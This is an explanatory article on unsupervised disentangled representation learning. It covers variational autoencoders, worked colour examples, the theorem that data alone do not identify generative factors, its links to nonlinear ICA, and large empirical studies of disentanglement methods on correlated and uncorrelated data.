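# Unsupervised disentangled representations and human concepts: why they differ, and what supervision can do about it

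## Latent factors, disentanglement and human concepts

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to describe complicated data, most often images, with a short list of numbers, each standing for one underlying property of the data. For a photograph of a face, the properties might be who the person is, which way the head points and where the light comes from. Most of this work is unsupervised, meaning that the training data has no labels for the properties or their values. The resulting numbers do not necessarily match the properties a person would list.

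Models in this field usually consist of two neural networks. An encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, called the representation, and each number is called a code. A decoder turns the representation back into something close to the original input. A black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels is 4,096 numbers, which these models typically compress into about ten codes. If the decoder can rebuild the image from those ten codes, they hold most of what varied from one image to the next.

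This assumes that data are generated in two steps, which *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) sets out. First, a few hidden ("latent") quantities, such as which object is present and where it sits, take random values. Those values then produce the observation. The hidden quantities are called generative factors, or factors of variation, and in real scenes they interact heavily. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes an image as the joint product of light sources, object shapes and surface materials, in which a shadow can create the illusion of an object's edge. Because these factors produce the image together, no single pixel corresponds to a light source.

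Informally, a representation is disentangled when a change in one factor changes one code. If an object moves left, for example, only one number should change. Locatello and colleagues note that no formal definition is widely accepted. The informal one also leaves room for disagreement about whether a factor may have several codes. Suppose a model has two codes for an object's temperature, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit. A change in temperature changes both codes, which breaks the informal rule, but each code depends only on temperature. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), who give this example in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, see no harm in the duplicate because a person can trace both codes back to the same factor. On this looser reading, each code should depend on at most one factor, and codes that mix several factors are entangled.

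### Why researchers wanted it

The idea goes back at least to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in the early 1990s, though the word "disentangling" came into use much later. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) explains the motive with an example about faces. Pictures of faces vary in identity and expression, and identity may well account for most of the variation in pixels, so a smile and a frown on the same face can be closer in pixel values than two smiles on different faces. One could train features that ignore identity in order to classify expressions, but those features would be useless for recognising people. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that it is often hard to know in advance which information later tasks will need, so the safest policy is to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical.

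Separated factors should also make later learning easier. If each factor's value is a simple function of a few codes, the learner only has to find the right codes for a new task that depends on one or two factors. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) even suggested that anyone who could separate the factors would have "almost solved the learning problem". Locatello and colleagues list other hopes from the literature, including learning from few examples, removing nuisance factors, and answering what-if questions by changing one part of the representation. People also expected the codes to be interpretable.

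That last expectation needs an extra step, because a code can track a real factor that nobody has a word for. Bengio and colleagues offer something like this step when they suggest that people named categories because of statistical structure in the world, which brains discovered and culture passed on. If so, a method that finds the structure should also find the named categories. The suggestion is plausible for cats and dogs, which form separate clusters with little in between. It is harder to apply to properties that vary smoothly, because the data have no gaps to show where one name should end and the next begin.

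### The variational autoencoder

Most unsupervised methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced this model. For each code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ instead of one fixed value. The model then draws the code from the bell curve they define, as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. Writing the draw this way lets training adjust μ and σ by the usual gradient methods. The decoder learns to rebuild the input from the drawn codes.

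The designer also fixes a prior, a distribution that the codes ought to follow before anyone has seen an input. Kingma and Welling use a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and spread 1 for every code. This prior is factorised: the joint probability is the product of the probabilities of the separate codes, so the value of one code gives no information about the others. For each input x, training pushes up the quantity

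E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes, p(x | z) is the decoder's distribution over inputs, and p(z) is the prior. The left-hand term measures reconstruction and is high when the decoder gives the original input a high probability. The right-hand term is a penalty that uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero only when the two are the same.

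When all the distributions are bell curves, the penalty is exactly the sum of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) over the codes. A code with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input adds no penalty and carries no information. A code that places an input precisely, say at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, adds about 3.8, so it is worthwhile only if it improves reconstruction by more than that. Training therefore tends to leave unneeded codes at μ = 0 and σ = 1.

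The link to disentanglement comes from the prior. Locatello and colleagues point out that the VAE variants designed for disentanglement all use training objectives meant to make the codes independent of each other across the whole data set. If the true factors vary independently, using one code per factor satisfies this requirement, but so do other arrangements. In two dimensions, a standard normal distribution is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so two codes that each blend both factors fit the prior equally well. Locatello and colleagues proved a much more general version of this point.

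### A colour on a screen

Suppose the data are flat patches of colour on a screen, and a program picks each patch's red, green and blue values independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The generative factors are then exactly these three values. A model that recovers them perfectly, with one code per channel, is perfectly disentangled by the informal definition.

People looking at the same patches speak of a pale red or a dark green. They talk about hue (roughly, the position in the rainbow), saturation (how vivid the colour is) and brightness. The web standards body W3C gives exact conversions in *CSS Color Module Level 4* (2022). In the HSL scheme, lightness is the average of the largest and smallest channel values, and hue is an angle that depends on which channel is largest and on the differences between channels. A related scheme uses hue, whiteness (the smallest of the three channel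 values) and blackness (1 minus the largest). Of these quantities, whiteness probably comes closest to "pale".

| Colour | Red, green, blue | Hue | HSL saturation | HSL lightness | Whiteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure red | 1, 0, 0 | 0° | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Pale red | 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0° | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Pure green | 0, 1, 0 | 120° | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Pale green | 0.8, 1, 0.8 | 120° | 100% | 90% | 80% |
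| Golden yellow | 1, 0.8, 0 | 48° | 100% | 50% | 0% |

To make pure red paler, one raises the green and blue codes together and leaves red alone. To make pure green paler, one raises red and blue. No single code makes every colour paler, so none corresponds to the word "pale". Changing one code can also alter more than one concept. Turning the blue code of the pale red down to zero makes the patch golden yellow, which changes both its hue and its whiteness. The model has still lost no information, since anyone can compute whiteness by taking the smallest of the three codes.

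Better unsupervised training would not obviously help, and might hurt. Whiteness and blackness can never add up to more than 1, so a patch that scores high on one must score low on the other. When the red, green and blue channels are independent and uniformly distributed, the correlation between whiteness and blackness is −1/3. An objective that rewards independent codes therefore favours red, green and blue over this human description.

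HSL only roughly matches how people see and describe colours. It gives pure blue and pure yellow the same lightness, 50%, although blue looks much darker. On the Lab scale, which colour scientists derived from experiments on human vision, W3C puts them at about 30% and 98%. The pale red in the table has an HSL saturation of 100%, though most people would not call it saturated. It is also unclear whether people find colours easier to work with in terms of hue, saturation and lightness. An older W3C page, *CSS3/Color/HSL*, called the scheme "far more intuitive" than red, green and blue. According to svgees.us' *Is HSL really easier to use?*, no well-controlled study has shown this, and when Douglas and Kirkpatrick compared colour pickers in 1996, they found no significant difference in speed or accuracy between RGB and a hue-based model. The example still holds because it depends only on the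 weaker claim that people have the word "pale" and no channel corresponds to it.

### Recovery, vocabulary and level of detail

Discussions of disentanglement often conflate three questions that are separate in the colour patch example: whether a method can recover the generative factors from the data, whether a given person uses the recovered factors, and how finely that person divides the world.

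Whether a method can recover the factors depends on the data and the assumptions, not on human judgement. For the patches, a method succeeds if its codes match the three channels up to harmless changes, such as a different order or a scale from 0 to 255. The factors are identifiable when the data and assumptions together allow only one answer, up to such changes. A method can also succeed partially. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) trained a VAE variant on a toy world where one object changes its shade of grey and moves around a grid, reappearing at the opposite edge when it steps off one. Three codes came to track horizontal position, vertical position and shade, but they did not capture the wrap-around, so squares that are neighbours across the edge ended up at opposite ends of a code.

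Different people may describe the same data with different concepts. Marconato and colleagues treat the person as a second observer, who receives the same data as the machine and sorts them into concepts that may differ arbitrarily from the generative factors. A colour-blind viewer, for example, cannot distinguish some of the wavelengths that helped to produce an image. Few shoppers could describe the biological processes that ripen an apple, which are generative factors, but nearly all of them use the concept "redness". The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. Marconato and colleagues call the match between codes and concepts alignment, and define it formally as a stricter condition than disentanglement. Recovering the generative factors perfectly does not guarantee alignment, nor is full recovery necessary for it. A colour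 model trained on people's labels for hue and paleness could suit its users well without a code for any single colour channel.

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, observe that human annotators rarely know the true generative process, so they label the factors as they perceive them. On this view, the labels record the annotators' concepts, even when a paper describes them as ground truth.

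Differences in the level of detail are easier to overlook. Higgins and colleagues define a representation as disentangled only relative to a chosen way of splitting up the changes that the world allows. Their grid world can be split into position and colour, or into horizontal position, vertical position and colour, and sometimes more finely. If position counts as one piece, its two codes can run along the grid's diagonals and the representation is still disentangled. Similarly, the colour piece can use either hue or red, green and blue. A model with one code per colour channel therefore suits somebody who only wants colour kept apart from position, but it has no single code for "pale". Marconato and colleagues similarly allow groups of codes to use different coordinates, such as polar coordinates for an object's position in the image, provided the person can follow the conversion.

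Sometimes no representation can disentangle factors at the level people find natural. Under the definition of Higgins and colleagues, for example, no representation can disentangle rotations about the three axes, even though pilots easily speak of pitch, roll and yaw. This is because turning an object 90° about one axis and then 90° about another leaves it in a different pose from the same turns in the reverse order.

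### Images with known factors

Researchers need to know the true factors to check whether a model has recovered them, and photographs do not come labelled with their factors. They therefore test on images generated by a program. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 black-and-white images of a single flat shape. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, in 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, and every combination appears exactly once. (Colour is nominally a sixth factor, but it is always white.) Matthey, Higgins and colleagues describe the dataset as a "unit test" of disentanglement, by analogy with the small checks programmers run on their code. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains 480,000 colour images of a solid object in a room, which vary in floor hue, wall hue, object hue, scale, shape and orientation,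 again with each combination appearing once.

Both datasets suit these methods because every combination of factor values appears equally often, which makes the factors exactly independent, as a factorised prior assumes. Factors in real photographs tend to be correlated, as cows and grass are.

The choice of factors also favours the model, though less obviously. The 3D Shapes files store red, green and blue values for every pixel, but the listed colour factors are hues, because the designers varied colour along an axis that people already name. A model with one code for wall hue has therefore both recovered a generative factor and matched a human concept, and its score does not distinguish the two. If the program had varied the wall's red, green and blue values independently, a model could have scored equally well with no code for "pale".

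Even in these datasets, the program's factors sometimes differ from the viewer's concepts. In dSprites, a square rotated by about 90 degrees looks almost the same as an unrotated one, but the two are labeled with very different orientations. If a model gives both squares the same orientation code, that code conflicts with the labels even though it matches what people see.

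## The theorem that data alone do not determine the factors

Some questions stay open however much data one collects. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a small example. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, then prints "heads" if the number is zero or more and "tails" otherwise. Someone who sees only the printout can work out only the ratio μ/σ. Heads comes up about 84% of the time whether μ and σ are both 1 or both 2. More draws would not help distinguish these settings, because both produce the same printouts with the same frequencies.

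Locatello and colleagues proved that data alone do not determine the factors in unsupervised disentanglement. For any set of independent, continuous factors, there is another set, each depending on all the original factors, that could have produced exactly the same data.

### Rotating two factors

The easiest case is the round cloud from the previous section, formed by two independent standard normal factors, a and b. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

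a′ = (a − b)/√2  b′ = (a + b)/√2

The probability density at a point is proportional to exp(−(a² + b²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the centre, which a rotation leaves unchanged. For example, the point a = 1, b = 0 becomes a′ = 0.71, b′ = 0.71, and the squares still add up to 1. The new coordinates are therefore independent standard normal variables, like the old ones, but each mixes both factors. Raising a by 1, for instance, raises both a′ and b′ by 0.71. Someone who has only the points cannot tell which pair of axes represents the original factors.

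Statisticians encountered this problem decades ago in factor analysis, which explains a set of measurements by hidden, normally distributed factors. They called it the factor rotation problem. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain it partly by counting. A normal distribution is determined by its means and covariances. With ten measurements and ten factors, the matrix that mixes the factors has 100 unknown entries, but the measurements give only 55 distinct variances and covariances.

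The theorem also applies to factors that are not normally distributed. Two uniform factors fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees produces a diamond, so a rotation alone would change the distribution. The proof by Locatello and colleagues therefore converts the factors to normal variables, rotates those, and converts them back.

This example uses the colour patches from the previous section with the blue channel switched off, so the factors are red and green, each uniform between 0 and 1. The conversion replaces each value with the standard normal value at the same percentile. A red value of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 1.28, because 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28. After the rotation, replacing each coordinate with its percentile returns it to the range from 0 to 1. The results appear in the table as dial 1 and dial 2.

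| Red, green | As normal values | After rotation | Dial 1, dial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | 0, 1.28 | −0.91, 0.91 | 0.18, 0.82 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 1.28, 1.28 | 0, 1.81 | 0.50, 0.97 |

Moving red alone from 0.5 to 0.9 moves both dials from 0.50 to 0.82. Yet the dials are still independent and uniform, and they fill the same square as red and green did. The conversions bend the axes so that the rotation does not change the distribution.

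### The exact statement

Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues covers any number of factors and any independent distributions with a density. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d), with d > 1, have a density that is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, each mapping the set of possible values of z onto itself, for which

- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u;
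- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every possible value u.

The theorem requires d > 1 because a single factor has no other factor to mix with. The product form means that the factors are independent, as in the VAE's prior. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer journal version, includes the same caveat. Because f is one-to-one, anyone who knows f can undo it, so the new factors lose no information.

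Without the condition on the derivatives, the theorem would be trivial, since swapping two identically distributed factors also leaves the distribution unchanged and keeps the factors disentangled. Under the condition, every new factor changes with every old one, except perhaps at points whose total probability is zero. Locatello and colleagues call z and f(z) "completely entangled". The equation for P means that z and f(z) have the same joint distribution, so the new factors are also independent of each other.

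The theorem requires a density, so it covers only factors that vary continuously. Strictly speaking, that leaves out dSprites, whose factors take a limited number of values, but the problem is if anything worse there. The dataset contains every combination of values once, so one could reassign the combinations to the images in any order and the factors would still be perfectly independent. Most such reassignments give nearly identical images very different values, and a preference for smooth decoders would exclude them. It would not exclude the dials, because they change smoothly with red and green.

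For more than two factors the proof takes the same detour, with a larger matrix in place of the 45-degree rotation. The matrix has to preserve distances and have no zero entries. Locatello and colleagues build one as A = I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and v is a column of numbers whose squares add up to 1. With ten factors and ten equal entries in v, A has 0.8 along its diagonal and −0.2 everywhere else. Raising one factor by 1 on the normal scale then raises its own new coordinate by 0.8 and lowers the other nine by 0.2 each. Varying v gives infinitely many such matrices. (The published proof drops a factor of 2 from the off-diagonal entries, which does not affect the argument.)

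### Two programs that paint the same patches

To see what this means for a learning method, suppose two programs paint colour patches. The red–green program draws a red value and a green value at random and paints the patch. The dial program draws two dial settings at random, works backwards through the steps above to find the red and green values, and paints the patch. The dial settings have the same distribution as the red and green values, so each program paints any given colour as often as the other does.

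Suppose a method learns one code for red and one for green. If the patches came from the red–green program, its representation is perfectly disentangled. If they came from the dial program, turning dial 1 from 0.5 to 0.9 while dial 2 stays at 0.5 moves red to 0.82 and green to 0.18, so one factor changes both codes. A method whose codes follow the dials is disentangled for the dial program but not for the red–green program. No method can be disentangled for both, because it receives the same patches from each program and has no other information to tell them apart.

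The argument holds even with infinite data, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. With that much data, even simple supervised methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers converge on the right answer. The argument also holds whatever the details of the variational autoencoder. A different training objective can change which program a method suits, but it cannot make the method suit both. The method may still find the true factors, but we cannot confirm this from the patches. In the experiments that accompany the theorem, Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

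### The older result on separating signals

Locatello and colleagues call the result "perhaps unsurprising", because a closely related result was already known in independent component analysis (ICA). ICA tries to recover independent source signals from mixtures of them, such as the voices of several speakers recorded by several microphones in the same room. In basic ICA, each recording is a weighted sum of the sources, x = As, where A is an unknown matrix.

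In this linear version, the recordings determine the sources up to order, scale and sign if the sources are independent and at most one is normal. Darmois and Skitovich proved this in the 1950s. For example, rotating two uniform factors that run from −0.5 to 0.5 by 45 degrees turns their square of possible values into a diamond. A new coordinate can reach 0.71 only at a corner of the diamond, where the other coordinate must be 0. The rotated coordinates are uncorrelated, but they are not independent because knowing one narrows down the other, so ICA can reject them.

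Mixing also tends to make a distribution look more normal. Excess kurtosis, a measure of the weight of a distribution's tails, is 0 for a normal variable, −1.2 for a uniform one and −0.6 for an equally weighted sum of two independent uniform ones. An ICA algorithm can therefore search for the combinations of recordings that look least normal. If the sources are normal, every rotation looks the same, so the search cannot identify them.

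Nonlinear ICA allows the mixture to be any smooth, invertible function, which is much closer to how a scene produces an image. This makes the detour through the normal distribution possible again, since it needs nonlinear steps that a matrix cannot provide. Assuming that the sources are not normal no longer helps, because a nonlinear transformation of a single component can give it any continuous distribution.

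Darmois had found the basic construction by 1952. For example, people's heights and weights are related, but we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. Someone at the 70th percentile is heavy for their height, whether they are short or tall, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and this percentile together determine the original data, so they could be its two independent components. But we could equally keep weight and use the percentile of height among people of the same weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, judged by independence alone, any measured variable could be one of the hidden components.

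Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, generalised the construction and showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing restricts the mixing function. The textbook *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) describes their procedure as a relative of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, the standard way of making vectors perpendicular one at a time. The procedure takes the variables in turn and makes each new component independent of all the earlier ones. Applying a linear transformation to the data first generally gives a different set of components.

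The construction produces independent components even from sources that were not independent, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out. Independent codes are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the true factors.

Locatello and colleagues mainly added a more severe form of mixing. Height remains a separate component in Darmois's construction, while their theorem gives an alternative in which every factor affects every coordinate. This directly addresses the informal definition of disentanglement, which probably helps explain why a known difficulty in signal processing became a central result in a different field.

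### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

The theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, so it does not show that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible for a particular kind of data, such as photographs. The process that produces photographs may have structure that rules out the mixed alternatives. A method can exploit such structure through an inductive bias, which is anything that makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the bias must lead the method to a specific solution, and that this solution must match the process that generated the data.

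The colour patches show that a restriction can make the answer unique without making it correct. If the decoder may only take weighted sums of independent, uniform codes, linear ICA applies and gives a unique answer, with one code for red and one for green. That answer is correct if the red–green program painted the patches, but the method returns the same answer, wrongly, if the dial program painted them.

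Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) name these properties separately in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. A model is statistically identifiable if every successful training run yields the same representation, up to simple changes, and structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the hidden factors. They proved an approximate version of statistical identifiability for models whose decoders distort distances only slightly. Retrained models then agree up to a rotation and a small error, and linear ICA can remove most of the rotation if the codes are suitably non-normal. To prove structural identifiability, they had to make a similar assumption about the process that generated the data. On several synthetic benchmarks, an ordinary autoencoder followed by linear ICA did about as well as the best existing methods, so the assumption is at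 least useful there.

Researchers have also found restrictions on the mixing function that make the sources identifiable. Hyvärinen and Pajunen obtained a solution that is unique up to a rotation for two sources, mainly by requiring the function to preserve angles locally. Taleb and Jutten studied linear mixtures in which each sensor then distorts its own reading, and showed that the sources are usually recoverable to the same extent as in linear ICA. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) reports only limited results of this kind over two decades, then adds its own for a fully unsupervised setting. More recently, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proved uniqueness for a broader class of models in which different factors change the data in perpendicular directions.

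Other approaches use different data. The classical counterexamples assume independent draws in no particular order, so the way sources change over time can provide the missing information. An extra observed variable that affects the factors can also provide it, and *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes using such a variable as a central way to restore identifiability.

### Unique factors without names

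Even unique factors may not match a person's concepts, as in the example of the word "pale", and sometimes an entangled alternative comes closer. With blue switched off, most people would probably describe the patches by how light they are and whether they look reddish or greenish. With dial 1 at 0.5, turning dial 2 changes the patch from black through olive to bright yellow. With dial 2 at 0.5, turning dial 1 changes it from green through olive to red. The dials only roughly match lightness and hue, but they seem closer to the everyday description than the red and green channels do, even though they are completely entangled with those channels in the theorem's sense.

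In the theorem, "entangled" always means entangled with respect to a particular set of factors, so this is not a contradiction. z and f(z) are mathematically interchangeable, and z is the right answer only under the assumption that it generated the data.

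## The study of 12,000 unsupervised models

Existing methods might still work well in practice if ordinary images have the right structure. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six leading methods of the time. All six are variational autoencoders with a modified training objective.

### Six versions of one objective

The simplest method, β-VAE, multiplies the KL penalty by a number β:

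E[ log p(x | z) ] − β KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and larger values increase the penalty on information in the codes. With β = 4, the code from the earlier example, at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, has to improve reconstruction by more than 15 instead of 3.8 to be worth using. Limiting the information in this way is meant to make the model give each factor its own code. AnnealedVAE replaces the penalty with γ|KL − C|, where γ is a large constant and C rises from zero during training. As C rises, the codes can hold a little more information, so the encoder can learn the factors one at a time, starting with the one that most improves reconstruction.

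Averaged over the data, the KL penalty splits into two parts:

average KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

I(x; z) is the mutual information, which measures how much the codes reveal about the input, and q(z) is the distribution of the codes over the whole data set. A large β therefore brings the codes closer to the independent prior, but it also removes information about the image. Kim and Mnih, who proposed FactorVAE, argued that removing information is neither necessary nor desirable. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE keep the ordinary VAE objective and subtract a separate penalty, the total correlation, multiplied by a weight γ:

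γ KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × … × q(z_d) )

The total correlation is zero exactly when the codes are independent. For two normally distributed codes with correlation ρ, it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is about 0.51 when ρ = 0.8. Both methods have to estimate the total correlation. FactorVAE trains an extra network to tell real lists of codes from lists with shuffled entries, while β-TCVAE uses an approximate formula on each batch of images.

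The two DIP-VAEs add a penalty that pushes the variance of each code towards 1 and the covariance between different codes towards 0. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the means μ, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the codes sampled around those means.

None of these penalties can solve the rotation problem directly, because rotating the round cloud doesn't change its total correlation or its covariances. If the methods do find the right axes, something else must be helping them, such as the network's design or the images.

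### How the experiment worked

Locatello and colleagues trained each method at six regularisation strengths (the weight on its penalty), with 50 random seeds for each strength. A seed determines a network's starting weights and other random choices. Across seven data sets, this produced 12,600 models and required about two and a half years of computation on one graphics processor. All models had the same network architecture, number of codes (ten) and length of training.

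Four of the seven data sets were dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D (images of cars) and SmallNORB (images of toys). The other three were versions of dSprites with random colours, a noisy background, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape. The study then scored each model with six metrics that compare its codes with the true factors. This comparison requires labels, although the models were trained without them.

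As the penalty strength rose, the total correlation of the randomly drawn codes generally fell. However, researchers normally use the means as the representation, and for several methods the means became more correlated at higher strengths. The noise in the drawn codes can hide a correlation between the means. For example, if two means have a correlation of 0.9 and a variance of 0.5 each, adding independent noise with variance 0.5 to each halves the correlation to 0.45 and lowers the total correlation from 0.83 to 0.11. A model can therefore have a low penalty even though its means are still correlated. DIP-VAE-I avoided this because it penalises the covariances of the means directly.

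### Methods, settings and luck

Locatello and colleagues then measured how well a model's training settings predicted its score. The objective alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, averaged over data sets and metrics. The objective and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the seed. In many cases, a lucky run with poor settings scored higher than an unlucky run with good ones.

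The results behind these averages differ greatly between data sets. The table gives the share of variance explained on each one, averaged over the six metrics.

| Data set | Objective alone | Objective and strength |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy dSprites | 19% | 32% |
| 3D Shapes | 20% | 56% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% |
| Coloured dSprites | 33% | 64% |
| dSprites | 34% | 60% |
| *Scream* dSprites | 63% | 77% |
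| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% |

On noisy dSprites the seed mattered more than everything else combined, but on SmallNORB the objective mattered most. The choice of method can therefore matter, though no method was consistently best. Some of the high percentages may reflect one method doing badly, as AnnealedVAE did on the *Scream* images. The percentages also depend on the six strengths that Locatello and colleagues chose in advance.

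### Why choosing a run needed labels

If good runs are partly luck, we could train many models and keep the best, but choosing the best without labels requires some other measure of quality. Locatello and colleagues checked whether the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the whole VAE objective or the total correlation tracked the disentanglement scores. None did so consistently, which is what the theorem would lead us to expect.

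The researchers also tried finding good settings on one labeled data set and using them on another. They counted how often a model with the transferred settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model. Choosing settings at random would score slightly above 50%, because ties count as wins.

| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

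The 80.7% figure is useful only when the data is already labelled. For new, unlabelled data, the right-hand column applies, and the settings help little. Choosing good settings also doesn't help in choosing a good random seed.

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by choosing settings with scores computed from labels, but Locatello and colleagues object that this is hidden supervision. Anyone who has the labels could use them in training, and should then compare the result with supervised methods. Reporting the best of many runs shows that a good model exists but does not help anyone find it without labels.

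### Learning from few examples

One of the main hopes for disentanglement was that later tasks could be learned from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from the codes, then dividing their accuracy after 100 examples by their accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. Classifiers trained on their codes were often more accurate overall on the dSprites variants, but this might be because some metrics also give higher scores to codes that hold more information.

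The result is weaker evidence against disentanglement than it may seem. Few of the models were well disentangled, so the experiment reveals little about what a reliably disentangled model could do. It also did not test interpretability.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models by adding an eighth data set, with images of a robotic arm, and reached the same main conclusions. Both versions used only independent factors.

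### When the factors are correlated

*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) tested the same six methods on correlated factors, in a study of 4,260 models. The paper introduces the study with the example that people with long feet tend to be tall, so foot length and height are correlated in photographs of people, although anyone can imagine a tall person with small feet.

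They created the correlations by changing how often each combination of factors appeared in training. With two factors c₁ and c₂ scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination was proportional to

exp( −(c₁ − c₂)² / 2w² )

where a smaller width w gives a stronger correlation. At w = 0.2, two values that differ by 0.5 occur together only about 4% as often as two equal values. In 3D Shapes, for example, Träuble and colleagues tied the object's size to the viewing angle, so that a large object almost never appeared at a small angle. The other factors still varied independently.

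With strong correlations, the models typically learned two codes that each mixed size and angle. One followed the main trend, in which size and angle rise together, and the other followed the smaller departures from it, in which one rises as the other falls. Träuble and colleagues gave each pair of factors a score that is higher when the two are harder to separate. For size and angle, the score rose with the strength of the correlation, from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.13 at w = 0.7, 0.26 at w = 0.4 and 0.38 at w = 0.2. The typical score for other pairs stayed at 0.08 or 0.09. The effect was much smaller on dSprites, where the strongest correlation gave 0.17 for the correlated pair and 0.13 for the others. The problem did not show up in standard metrics computed over all the factors.

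Träuble and colleagues also proved a result that explains this. Suppose a model has independent codes but the true factors are correlated, and some smooth, reversible map can turn one distribution into the other. The model can then fit the data perfectly only if its codes are entangled. If it had one independent code for size and one for angle, it would also generate large objects at small angles, which the training data do not contain. The true factors therefore fit worse than the entangled ones, whereas in the earlier theorem both fit equally well. As a result, a method that gets better at fitting the data may get worse at disentangling it.

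This is a serious difficulty for human concepts, because the things people name are often correlated, as whiteness and blackness were in the colour patches. Mixed codes can still be meaningful, as with foot length and height. If the two measurements are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 and scaled to the same spread, their sum and difference are independent, and the sum accounts for 90% of the total variance. Most people would call the sum "size". The difference means something like "long feet for their height", which has no common name. A shoemaker might want the difference, while a doctor tracking a child's growth would want height by itself. The correlations in the data determine which codes an independent model tends to learn, regardless of what its user needs.

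The entangled models had still learned much about the images, but their axes did not line up with the individual factors. One model could reconstruct large objects at small angles, although its training data contained none, and its codes for these images continued the regular pattern of its codes for the training images.

This probably explains why so few labels could repair the models. Träuble and colleagues took a trained model, found the two codes that mixed the correlated factors, and used linear regression to replace them with predictions of the factors. With 100 labelled images, about 0.02% of the data set, one score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 and another from 0.26 to 0.10. Using 10,000 labels brought little further improvement. The method worked less well when the mixing spread over more than two codes or when a factor had no natural order.

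Other models learned from pairs of images that differed in one factor, without being told which one. These models often scored as perfectly disentangled on a standard metric at every strength of correlation. The pairs followed the correlation, so the models did not need to see unusual combinations such as a large object at a small angle.

### Diffusion models and discrete codes

The VAEs in these studies are now old, and newer methods score much higher on some of the same tests. Several of these methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Flow matching, a closely related technique, learns the direction and speed at which noise should move to become an image.

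*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that extracts a set of vectors from an image, each intended to represent one factor. The model divides the movement from noise to image into one part per vector, and a penalty discourages the parts from overlapping. On simulated images of a robotic arm with seven factors, it scored 0.931 on the FactorVAE metric and 0.710 on the DCI disentanglement metric (1 is perfect on both). The best VAE in the comparison scored 0.410 and 0.300. The gains over earlier diffusion methods were small, which suggests that most of the improvement came from replacing the VAE. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), which also uses a diffusion decoder, reports finding all six factors in 3D Shapes.

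Both methods represent each factor by a vector, not a single number. This lets the model encode more about each factor, but it also makes the task easier, because a vector for wall colour can count as disentangled even if none of its entries corresponds to hue or paleness. The user may therefore be able to say what the vector represents but not what its individual entries mean.

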